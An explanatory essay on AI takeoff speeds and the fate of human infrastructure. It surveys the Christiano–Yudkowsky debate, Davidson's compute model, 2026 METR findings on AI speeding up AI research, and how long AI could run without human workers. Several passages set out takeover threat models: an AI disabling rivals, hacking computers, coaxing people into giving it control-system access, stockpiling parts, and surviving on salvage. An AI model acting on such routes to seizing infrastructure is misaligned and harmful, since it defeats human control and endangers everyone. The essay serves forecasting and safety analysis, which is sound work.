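# Gradual and discontinuous AI takeoff and the fate of human infrastructure

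## What do gradual and discontinuous takeoff mean, and which infrastructure is at stake?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far more capable than humanity as a whole. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes it more loosely as AI going from having little influence in the world to having overwhelming influence. The literature on takeoff consists mostly of forecasts, economic models and comparisons with earlier technologies, and writers disagree about how a takeoff would go. In a gradual takeoff, people widely deploy increasingly capable AI, which transforms the economy before any system could overpower humanity. In a discontinuous (or sudden) takeoff, one system or project jumps far ahead while the physical economy has changed little.

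Both kinds of takeoff would begin in a world that already has power stations, mines, ports, chip plants, farms and houses. Economists call the total of an economy's buildings, machines and other durable productive assets its capital stock. Human infrastructure is the physical capital that people have built, and AI depends on much of it. The kind of takeoff that occurs may determine what happens to the rest, and to the parts AI depends on once it has something better.

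### Speed and continuity

The word "takeoff" tends to blur together two properties. The simpler one is speed, or how long the takeoff lasts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* set much of the vocabulary, called a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days.

The length of a takeoff depends on where you start measuring. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures from when AI can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it can do 100%. It gives about even odds that this takes less than three years, assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100. If takeoff is instead measured from 20% to 100% of the tasks in AI research, the odds drop to about 30%. The expected events are the same in both cases, but AI reaches the 20% mark earlier in AI research, so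 the second measure covers a longer period.

A takeoff is continuous if progress stays on its earlier trend, and discontinuous if progress jumps off it. A takeoff can be fast and still continuous. In an example from a commenter on *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10³³ elementary arithmetic operations to train, and superintelligence takes 10³⁴, about three times as many. If developers roughly triple their computing power each year, the two events fall about a year apart without any departure from the trend. A takeoff can also be slow and discontinuous. This would happen if a new design lifted AI overnight from mediocre assistant to first-rate scientist, but progress was then very slow for thirty years because experiments take time.

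Whether progress looks smooth also depends on what you measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it rises from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a third-tier journal, but when it rises from 66 to 200, society becomes unrecognisable within the year. Although the rate of improvement is constant, the change would feel sudden to people living through it.

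### A test on world output

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued for what he called a slow takeoff and gave the phrase a checkable meaning. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. (He expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling as well.)

World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten, which means growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19% a year. To meet the test, the world must therefore go through several years of growth at about six times today's rate before growth reaches 100%. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, suggests in its textbook that a slow takeoff might show up as growth of 10–30% a year before a further acceleration, but four years at the bottom of that range would add only 46%, well short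 of the doubling required.

Two made-up economies show how the test works. In both, everything apart from AI produces a constant 100 units a year. In the first, AI output starts at about 2 units and grows 2.5-fold each year. In the second, it starts at roughly a ten-thousandth of a unit and grows tenfold each year.

| Total output in year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
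| AI output grows 2.5-fold a year | 102 | 105 | 113 | 132 | 180 | 300 | 600 |
| AI output grows tenfold a year | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100.1 | 101.3 | 112.5 | 225 |

Both economies have their first one-year doubling between year 5 and year 6. In the first economy, output had nearly tripled over the previous four years, from 105 to 300, so that economy passes. In the second, output rose only from 100 to 112.5 over the same four years, so that economy fails.

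But AI output in the economy that fails the test never jumped. It grew by the same factor every year and was too small to notice until just before the end. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects to the test on these grounds, arguing that AI can improve steadily without visibly affecting output until it is nearly transformative. Christiano replied that the dividing line is roughly a tripling of AI output each year. At that rate, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces as much as everything else, because total output then goes from 100 + 100 to 100 + 300. Four years earlier, AI output was a little over 1, so total output has already risen from 101 to 200, and the slightest ordinary growth in the rest of the economy completes the four-year doubling. If AI output grows faster than that, the one-year doubling begins while AI is still a modest share of the economy, and total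 output grows little in the four years before it. The calculation treats AI and human workers as perfect substitutes, which Christiano thinks is too simple.

So the test is poor at detecting discontinuities in AI itself, but it may measure something more useful for infrastructure. By year 5 of the first economy, AI accounts for two thirds of all output, and much of the world's industry has presumably developed around it. In the second, AI accounts for 11%, up from about 1% a year earlier. Anyone running a power station there would get about as little warning as from a true jump. Critics also object to output as a measure, chiefly because an AI could become dangerous before it produces much that anyone buys.

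*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that the word "slow" misleads people into expecting more calendar time, when a smooth takeoff could easily arrive sooner than a sharp one because AI would speed up AI research throughout instead of only at the end. One commenter there recalls Christiano's "slow" as the industrial revolution a hundred times faster, which would take about a year and a half. Another thinks he meant five to ten years, which is still not slow by the standards of railway construction.

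### Where the contrast comes from

The disagreement is a decade older than Christiano's test. Dai and Crowley's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and again in person in June 2011. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the exchange as a book. Hanson expected AI to arrive the way farming and industry did, through many inventions by many people. Yudkowsky expected a "FOOM", which *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes him as defining as a fast, local rise in capability, over weeks or hours, to a system that could probably deliver full-scale molecular nanotechnology (hypothetical machines that build products by placing molecules, and could copy themselves without conventional factories). Hanson, in *Foom Debate, Again*, restated this as the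 claim that a cheap, unnoticed project in a basement could become able to take over the world in about a weekend. He objected that such events are rare, counting only three sudden and lasting increases in overall growth in the last few million years, which came with humans, farming and industry. Factories were part of the argument from early on. In a preliminary exchange in June 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that a self-improving AI with molecular nanotechnology would not be bound even to an economy that doubled every month, nor to cooperation with large societies of its equals. Such an AI could do without the suppliers and customers that Hanson's AIs would need. By 2018, according to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano had taken over the gradualist side of the argument and dropped Hanson's assumption that the first such AIs would be uploaded human brains.

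### What the infrastructure does for an AI

If the dispute is partly about whether AI needs the existing economy, it makes sense to sort infrastructure by what each piece does for an AI.

Some infrastructure runs the AI. A model needs data centres, the networks between them, cooling, and above all electricity, which depends on power stations, transmission lines, transformers and fuel supplies. A failure here takes effect almost at once. However capable the model is, it stops running when the grid is down and the backup generators run out of fuel.

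Other infrastructure reproduces the AI by making the machines it runs on and replacing them when they wear out. This supply chain runs from mines and smelters through makers of chemicals, machine tools and chip-making equipment to the chip plants, with ships and railways linking the stages. An AI that lost all of this could run for a while on the hardware it had, but it could not grow, and each failed chip or burnt-out power transformer would slightly reduce its capacity.

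The remaining infrastructure mainly serves people, and includes housing, farms, shops, hospitals and schools. Farmland alone covers far more land than all the world's data centres. AI systems don't need food or housing, but the power station technicians, miners and ore carrier crews they depend on do. As long as AI needs human labour, a wheat field is a distant part of its supply chain. That dependence ends only with self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems with enough robots and industry to maintain and expand themselves without human labour.

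Some infrastructure serves both AI and people. The same grid can power a data centre and a hospital, and the same road can carry copper and groceries. An AI, or a company acting for one, might therefore maintain a shared asset well for its own purposes while the people who used to depend on it get less and less from it. For example, a town's substations could be kept in good condition while all of their power goes to a server hall.

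### Five things that can happen to a factory

A car factory is *maintained* if somebody keeps repairing it and making cars in it. It is *converted* if the owner replaces the assembly line with one that makes robots but keeps the building, the power connection and the rail siding. It is *abandoned* if nobody has any use for it or bothers to pull it down, so rain and rust destroy it over some decades.

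The remaining fates are quicker. The factory is *dismantled* when someone wants its materials or its land, so the steel goes to a furnace and the site is used for solar panels. It may also be *destroyed as a side effect*, even though nobody wants anything from it, because two sides fought over a power station next door, or because a huge industrial project nearby poisoned the air or flooded the valley.

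Dismantling and side-effect destruction leave much the same empty lot, but they have different explanations. Dismantling requires that the materials or land be worth the effort of taking them. Side-effect destruction requires only that whoever causes it doesn't care enough to avoid it. Abandonment requires even less, only that maintenance stop. A single factory can go through several of these outcomes. For example, it could be maintained for ten years of takeoff and scrapped in the eleventh, so the claim that it survived the takeoff is incomplete without a date.

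A simple thesis is that a gradual takeoff uses human infrastructure and a sudden one destroys it, but either half could be wrong. AI that grows through the economy has to buy electricity and chips, which gives the owners of power stations and chip plants a strong reason to keep them running and build more. However, it might use those facilities only until it had paid for something better. AI that suddenly outgrows the economy might have no use for chip plants and might use the land they stand on for something else, but it might also have nothing to run on except the grid that people had built.

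## Is a gradual or a sudden takeoff more likely?

Nobody has observed an AI takeoff, so the two sides argue mostly by comparison. Gradualists point to earlier technologies, which people usually developed in many small steps. Those who expect a sudden takeoff point to evolution and nuclear physics, where small changes have sometimes had enormous effects. In 2026 both sides also began arguing over measurements from inside the AI companies.

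### Weaker versions come first

Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* that the pursuit of profit makes a gradual takeoff more likely. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half as much money would probably have paid for an AI that could only transform the world, and its owner would have had six months of enormous profits. Investors rarely pass up such returns, so somebody would build and sell the weaker AI first, and the economy would already have changed by the time the stronger one existed.

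AI companies sell weaker versions of their systems while they develop stronger ones. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini models. That revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026.

In a 2021 reply to Christiano's essay, Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first but denied that its effects would be only slightly smaller. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none of them flew just as well at a fifth of its speed. No one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. Similarly, a company might make good money for six months from a superb AI translator without coming close to doubling world output.

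Todd's figures partly support each of them. The early sales that Christiano predicted are happening. But he draws the line between slow and fast takeoff at roughly a tripling of AI output each year, and sales have been growing faster than that. If sales roughly track output and kept growing at the recent rate until AI rivalled the rest of the economy, the takeoff would count as fast by his definition, even though companies had sold every intermediate version. Growth that fast rarely lasts, so the rate may well drop long before then.

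### One insight or thousands of details

Hanson doubts that any one discovery could turn a mediocre AI into a brilliant one, which makes a sudden takeoff harder to imagine. In nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another, because getting many details right mattered more. Tomasik quotes him with approval in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* and adds that, in his experience, algorithms matter less than data. Using more data takes more hardware, which generally grows steadily. Even knowing how to specify an optimal agent might not help much. Marcus Hutter's AIXI does so mathematically, but running it would take an astronomical amount of computing.

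Hanson also thinks a project could only become much better at learning by improving at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which is very hard for a small team. Anders Sandberg, whom Tomasik also quotes, similarly argues that as knowledge grows, people have to specialise, so a project needs specialists in every area to lead in all of them. This argument weakens once AI can do the specialists' work, since a small team could then run thousands of copies of it.

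Yudkowsky's counterexamples include AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and did far better than people in the field expected. Another is the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, though it is a mixed example. The design dates from 2017 and matured in 2022, and researchers can plot graphs on which its advantage over competing designs looks modest, according to *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*. So the best-known insight in modern AI took about five years to change much outside the laboratory. That fits Hanson's experience better than Yudkowsky's expectations, although a few decades of AI research can hardly rule out a more powerful insight.

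### Trading with the economy or outgrowing it

Another argument against a sudden takeoff, which Tomasik finds among the more convincing, comes from J. Storrs Hall, who writes on AI and nanotechnology. Hall argues that an AI trying to become a superpower by improving itself in isolation would have to outpace the entire world economy, which Tomasik put at 7 billion people plus their natural resources and physical capital. It would do much better to specialise in what it does best, sell that, and buy everything else. Tomasik observes that the many people who want power tend to go into finance, lobbying or technology instead of planning world domination on their own.

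The argument works even for an AI much cleverer than any person. If it is brilliant at writing software but has no smelter, it will get copper sooner by selling software than by working out how to build a smelter. That remains true as long as the economy makes something the AI needs more cheaply than the AI could. Trade also gives the AI a reason to want mines, ports and power stations to keep working.

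Tomasik considers two exceptions. The first is that an AI might think of a strategy for world domination that no human has thought of. He doubts this, but grants that a very alien mind makes surprises more plausible. The second is that an AI might spread copies of itself across the internet. He points out that a good way to spread is to become a useful product that many people want to install, in which case the AI would again be relying on trade.

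Once its copies are everywhere, the AI might quietly disable rival projects, break into other computers, or persuade people to give it access to sensitive control systems. Tomasik finds this more plausible than rapid self-improvement, and thinks that even an AI of human-level intelligence might take control of human infrastructure this way. Hall's argument therefore explains why an AI would gain power gradually, but not why it would keep trading once it could take what it wanted. Yudkowsky's answer, since 2008, has been that an AI with molecular nanotechnology would not need trading partners in the first place.

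### Thresholds

In a lump of uranium, each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. At a factor of 0.999, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 they grow to about 22 billion. This 0.2% increase turns a reaction that dies out into one that runs away, although the underlying physics stays the same as the factor passes 1.

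*If Anyone Builds It* argues that intelligence has at least one threshold where small steps lead to a large jump in ability. Human and chimpanzee brains have much the same parts, and humans have no extra engineering module that would explain the Moon landings. The main difference in gross anatomy is that the human brain is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew by small steps, yet an immense gap in ability opened quite quickly by evolutionary standards. Nobody knows where the threshold is for AI. An AI might cross it by growing three or four times larger, or crossing it might take a different design and a decade of science.

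Christiano answers that natural selection favored whatever helped chimpanzees survive, and their ability to build things was a by-product that could change abruptly. AI developers, by contrast, aim to make their systems useful. If general intelligence is a great help, they will build it in as early as they can, while it is still crude, and improve it from there.

Yudkowsky found it quite plausible that general intelligence would first appear in a crude system. But he thought somebody would soon give that system a hundred times as much computing power, and he saw no reason why it would then take years to become dangerous. Humans also show that some fairly small change to a primate brain opens up a huge range of skills at once.

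A single evolutionary event is weak evidence either way. Christiano gives a good reason why it may be a poor guide to AI, and the companion page gives another: AI systems have had some knowledge of language, science and industry from the start, so acquiring them may not transform AI as it transformed our ancestors. But neither reason rules out some other threshold that AI has yet to reach.

### Why output might not rise first

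Even an AI that improves smoothly could affect the physical economy suddenly if regulations keep it out until it is powerful enough to ignore them. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that people could already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait was bureaucracy, so an AI that did the design in an hour would hardly speed anything up. Many countries also make it hard to build houses, and an AI that could build them would face the same laws. He therefore expected world output to grow at an ordinary rate, perhaps 5% a year, without ever reaching Christiano's four-year doubling, until an AI became powerful enough to ignore the rules and everybody died.

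Christiano replies that today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast to deploy, so there should be AI in between that takes an intermediate time. This is persuasive for software, which a firm can adopt in an afternoon, but less so for power stations, which need land, permits and electrical transformers no matter who designs them.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo took the objection further and argued that economic output is a poor warning sign. He thinks people should worry about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to influence how AI turns out. More capable AI leads to both faster growth and loss of control, each after its own delay, and growth does not necessarily come first. A new technology may take years to spread through the world economy, while an AI seeking control only has to neutralise its opponents.

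He found a precedent in European conquest. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not really pick up until about 1850. People in Mexico or Java who relied on growth figures would have recognised the threat far too late. Economists have also found that major inventions such as the steam engine can lower output at first, while firms pay to reorganise around them.

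Kokotajlo also described the opposite case, in which people lose control before growth accelerates. Suppose the first human-level AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thinking. It can outmanoeuvre its opponents, but it is too expensive to transform the economy, and shortages of computing power limit its use further. When output does accelerate, it does so gradually enough to pass Christiano's test. Christiano read the argument and still expected growth to come first, partly because companies can develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier technologies. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return will probably come first, though he is not confident. The European example cannot show which will come first with AI, but it does show that the two can happen at different times.

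### Davidson's model of AI improving AI

Christiano thinks that AI which is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky replies, returning to the neutron example, that a feedback loop just below its threshold behaves nothing like one just above it. The steepness of the takeoff depends on how much each improvement speeds up the next. In 2023, Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, tried to calculate this.

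Davidson's model in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures takeoff from the point where AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to the point where it can automate 100%. A task counts once firms would find it profitable to automate and could do so within a year. AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable. Davidson guessed that going from 20% to 100% would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

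Without any help from AI, researchers and investors would raise effective compute about threefold a year, so the crossing would take eight years. The full model adds two feedback loops. Impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs, and AI takes over a growing share of the research on algorithms and chips. The estimates changed as Davidson refined the calculation:

| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
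|---|---|
| Simple version, without help from AI | 8 |
| More careful account of human investment, still without help from AI | 12 |
| AI does a growing share of the research | 5 |
| Median of many runs with uncertain inputs | 3 |

The runs vary widely around that median. A tenth finish in under ten months, and another tenth take more than twelve years.

The research loop becomes so strong because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Davidson assumed that, by the time human-level AI exists, doubling the quality of AI software will take 4 million researcher-years. The computers that trained the AI could then use a tenth of their capacity to run about 100 million copies of it as researchers, which would finish the doubling in about a month.

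That assumes the copies don't spend most of the month waiting for experiments or new chips. Davidson represented such bottlenecks with ρ, a parameter from economics that describes how well plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. A negative ρ means that plentiful work is a poor substitute, and Astral Codex Ten reports that he chose −0.5. In a simplified version of the model, AI does a share *s* of research tasks in unlimited quantity and people do the rest at their old pace. Research can then speed up by a factor of at most (1 − *s*)^(1/ρ), which for ρ = −0.5 equals 1/(1 − *s*)². The maximum speed-up is 1.6-fold with 20% of tasks automated, fourfold with half and a hundredfold with 90%. Bottlenecks therefore hold research back until most tasks are automated and stop mattering near the end, so the takeoff starts slowly and then speeds up sharply.

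The model isn't evidence against a jump, because it assumes that capabilities improve continuously with research effort. It also ignores delays in deployment, which matter a great deal for factories and power stations. Davidson used judgement to adjust for factors like these, and got the same median of about three years but even wider uncertainty.

Parts of the model quickly became outdated. It predicted that investors would recognize AI's importance in about 2034 and that cognitive work would be fully automated in about 2043. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten already thought the date for investors was far too late.

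### The evidence in late 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest assessment so far of AI speeding up AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining the AI company Anthropic. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but called this figure very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

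The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In informal polls, employees said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says one could argue that the publicly available models show a single step up, at a model called Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate. The acceleration becomes clear only with Anthropic's unreleased models.

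METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that AI would automate AI research much sooner than he had thought, but he became only moderately more inclined to expect an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that point. In his account, better models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces better models. The supply of labour has grown much faster than he expected. A twofold speed-up also rules out the most severe views about bottlenecks, but a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow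 progress later, when AI labour is far more plentiful.

Broader indices show fast progress without an obvious break. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on it in November 2026, beating the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) write in *The Epoch Brief* that the new score is above the earlier trend but caution that it is one data point.

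METR defines an AI's task horizon as the time a human needs for tasks that the AI completes half the time. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled about every four months. But a sudden jump in the horizon does not necessarily mean a sudden jump in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

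In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new test suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but AI did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

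Progress inside the companies looks similarly uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its AI agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, while the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply. He finds that the length of task agents at OpenAI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts predicted.

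Firms elsewhere have changed even more slowly. Individuals have adopted AI quickly, and Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that near-daily use has more than doubled. But a factory's employees can consult an AI every day without the factory changing how it runs.

### What the gap means for infrastructure

A gradualist can take the gap between capability and deployment as a sign that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. Real work is messy and needs judgement, and METR found AI weakest at such work. Even at OpenAI, people remain central to research. If an AI needs the same judgement to overpower humanity as to run a business, it should become useful throughout the economy before it becomes dangerous.

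People who expect a sudden takeoff can see the same gap as the start of what they predicted. A few companies hold the most capable models, which are unreleased, while most of the physical economy operates as before. If skill at programming and other easily checked work is enough to automate AI research, AI could become far more capable without first learning to manage a steelworks, and it might develop judgement along the way.

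The evidence so far fits continuous progress that has recently sped up, and no measurement yet shows a jump of the kind a single new design might cause. But continuous progress could still be sudden for the physical economy. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano, the most prominent gradualist, now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months. Zvi is more cautious and puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below half. If Christiano's new forecast came true, world output would not have time for the four-year doubling in his own test. He would have been right that AI progress is smooth, but wrong about how much the economy would change first.

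The fate of infrastructure depends mostly on how much physical industry is automated when AI first becomes able to overpower people. If robots already dig ore, make chips and repair power lines by then, an AI could seize a working industrial system and run it without human help. Otherwise, it would take over machines that it could not maintain. This automation has begun, but only on a small scale. According to the PYMNTS article *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, so somebody would still have to deal with about one failure in every 25 attempts. If AI became able to overpower people in the next year or two, people would still be running nearly all of the world's mines, chip plants and power grids. If bottlenecks delayed it for a few decades,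 most of that work might already be automated.

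## Could AI systems keep running without people?

How long an AI could run the world's machines without people determines how much human infrastructure, and how many of its workers, the AI would have to preserve.

### The dependence argument

Yudkowsky has written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everybody on Earth dropping dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose, because the AI would eventually stop running if everyone died tomorrow. AI runs on electricity from a grid that human workers operate, and the grid has countless parts that break. By the group's estimate, GPUs (the processors that run most AI) last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created.

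AI Impacts accepts that the AI might learn to do all this work itself, but points out that it couldn't be confident without practising, and that people would notice an AI running its own chip plant far more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. Better robots wouldn't remove the problem, because the work takes skill as well as dexterity. Most people have the dexterity, but hardly any of them could run a chip plant. The AI might instead persuade or coerce the people who have the skills, but it would need the cooperation of a very large group scattered across many countries.

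The argument only applies to an AI that needs to keep existing to achieve its goals. An AI whose goal was to minimise human-caused global warming could kill everyone, shut down a week later and still succeed. AI Impacts takes this possibility seriously, but thinks an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize power.

A commenter on the AI Impacts post complained that it lists obstacles without trying to solve them as the AI would. For example, an AI could stockpile spare parts or arrange for a data centre to have its own power plant, and neither would look odd for a technology company. The argument that AI systems need people to keep running is therefore good when applied to an AI that kills everyone on short notice, but much weaker for one that has prepared for years.

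### What it takes to replace one chip

A GPU in a data centre turns about a kilowatt of electricity into heat, as much as a small electric heater. Pumps and chillers have to carry that heat away while the chip is working, so a hall full of GPUs can overheat within minutes of a cooling failure. Technicians replace the pumps, fans and power supplies that wear out.

Electricity reaches a data centre through transformers, which change its voltage. A large transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes. Specialised factories build each one to order, and utilities often wait two years or more for delivery. The supply also depends on line crews, who cut back trees and repair storm damage, and on power stations with their own operators and fuel deliveries.

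Replacements for failed GPUs come from chip plants. TSMC, a Taiwanese company with more than 80,000 employees, makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Each silicon wafer goes through many hundreds of steps over roughly three months. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the high-speed memory that sits next to the processor.

TSMC prints circuit patterns onto the wafers with light, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that can print with it. Inside each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second to produce the light, and mirrors from the German firm Zeiss focus it. ASML employs more than 40,000 people and buys parts from thousands of suppliers. Customers typically wait over a year for a machine.

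The silicon for chip wafers is melted in crucibles of extremely pure quartz, much of which comes from mines near a single town, Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Other firms supply light-sensitive coatings, solvents and gases from their own refineries and chemical plants. All of these sites need grid electricity and equipment that contains chips, so chip production depends on its own output.

Nobody knows how many people all this takes. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk magazine with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions. She would like someone to map the whole chain and track the number as it shrinks. An AI that needed a million people would have to keep a society going, while one that needed a thousand might get by with people it had coerced or won over.

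### How soon the machines would stop

Some defenders of the dependence argument expect that if everyone disappeared tomorrow, the grid would collapse within days, nearly all power would be gone within two weeks, and the rest of industry would fail in the following weeks or months. Their critics expect that hydroelectric and nuclear plants would run by themselves for weeks or months, and solar panels for far longer. Human demand for electricity would also fall, leaving more for the data centres.

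Without people, the grid would probably fail quickly. Supply and demand have to match from second to second, and human operators deal with the imbalances that automatic controls can't handle. Even falling demand can cause failures, because generators disconnect to protect themselves if demand drops faster than they can slow down. In August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees while a software fault disabled the control room's alarms. By that evening, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power, even though operators were on duty. An unattended grid would soon have a similar fault, and nobody would restart it. Many coal-fired power stations would stop even sooner, because their bunkers hold only about a day's worth of coal and nobody would refill them.

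Without people, a nuclear reactor would stop running before it used up its fuel, which usually lasts a year or more. Reactors normally shut down automatically when the grid collapses, but their hot fuel still needs cooling, often by pumps that run on diesel generators with perhaps a week's supply of diesel. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, a tsunami knocked out the backup generators and three reactors melted down within days. An estimate of "months" therefore seems too hopeful for an unmanaged reactor.

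Dams do better because operators already run many hydroelectric stations remotely, with nobody on site, and the river keeps flowing. A dam could plausibly power a nearby data centre for months before debris blocked its intakes or a bearing failed. But somebody would first have to separate the dam and the data centre from the failing grid, then keep the dam's output matched to the data centre's demand. An AI with access to the control systems might manage this, and it could also shut down the rest of the grid in an orderly way instead of letting it crash.

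Solar panels typically lose less than 1% of their output each year and can work for 30 years. The inverters that turn their output into ordinary mains power wear out sooner, and most home inverters switch off when the grid fails. An engineer could get around that with car batteries and some wiring, and so could a capable AI controlling a robot with good enough hands.

Many of the chips would outlast the grid by years. AI Impacts' figure of five to seven years is plausible for GPUs run hard around the clock, while critics of the dependence argument expect chips to last for decades. Both estimates could be right, because an AI that couldn't replace its chips would presumably run them gently. Heat speeds up much of the wear in a chip. Engineers often model the rate of wear as proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is an energy that depends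 on the kind of wear. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, running a chip at 50°C instead of 80°C slows the wear about eightfold. Solder joints and power supplies can still fail, but a robot could repair those more easily than it could repair a processor.

If one GPU in six failed each year, 16% would be left after a decade. If one in thirty failed each year, 71% would. Even at the higher failure rate, the AI could make up for the losses if its software became 20% more efficient each year. Reliable electricity would run short long before chips did.

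### Living on salvage

Some critics of the dependence argument think an AI could start again from almost nothing. In their scenario, everyone has died, and an AI about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann is running on a single chip with a solar panel and two robots it controls remotely. It can run another copy of itself whenever the robots find another chip and panel, and it can do more work whenever they build another robot from scavenged parts. Crude fingerless robots that students built for about $20,000 can already vacuum and cook a meal when a person steers them. The AI could also scavenge spare parts from all over the world, including the GPUs in homes and big data centres, so it could spend decades rebuilding a chip industry.

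At least one defender of the dependence argument, who had assumed that the AI would rely on the grid, conceded that an AI with its own solar panels could rebuild the supply chains, although slowly and with difficulty.

The scenario depends on the AI being small. Today's largest models don't fit on one chip. A server with eight GPUs draws about 10 kilowatts, and a 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 70 watts after allowing for nights and clouds. One server would therefore need around 140 panels and a large bank of batteries. Two clumsy robots would take a while to collect those, and the first server would have to keep running in the meantime. A safer start might need a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots about as capable as people. An AI could get all of that fairly easily in an economy full of robots, but not in today's economy.

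An AI that relied on salvage would treat human infrastructure mostly as a source of parts. It would take solar panels from houses and chips from data centres, and leave the rest to decay.

### Surviving, maintaining and expanding

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, asks whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. An AI that kept running for 20 years by scavenging would not meet this test. The test combines abilities that an AI could acquire at different times.

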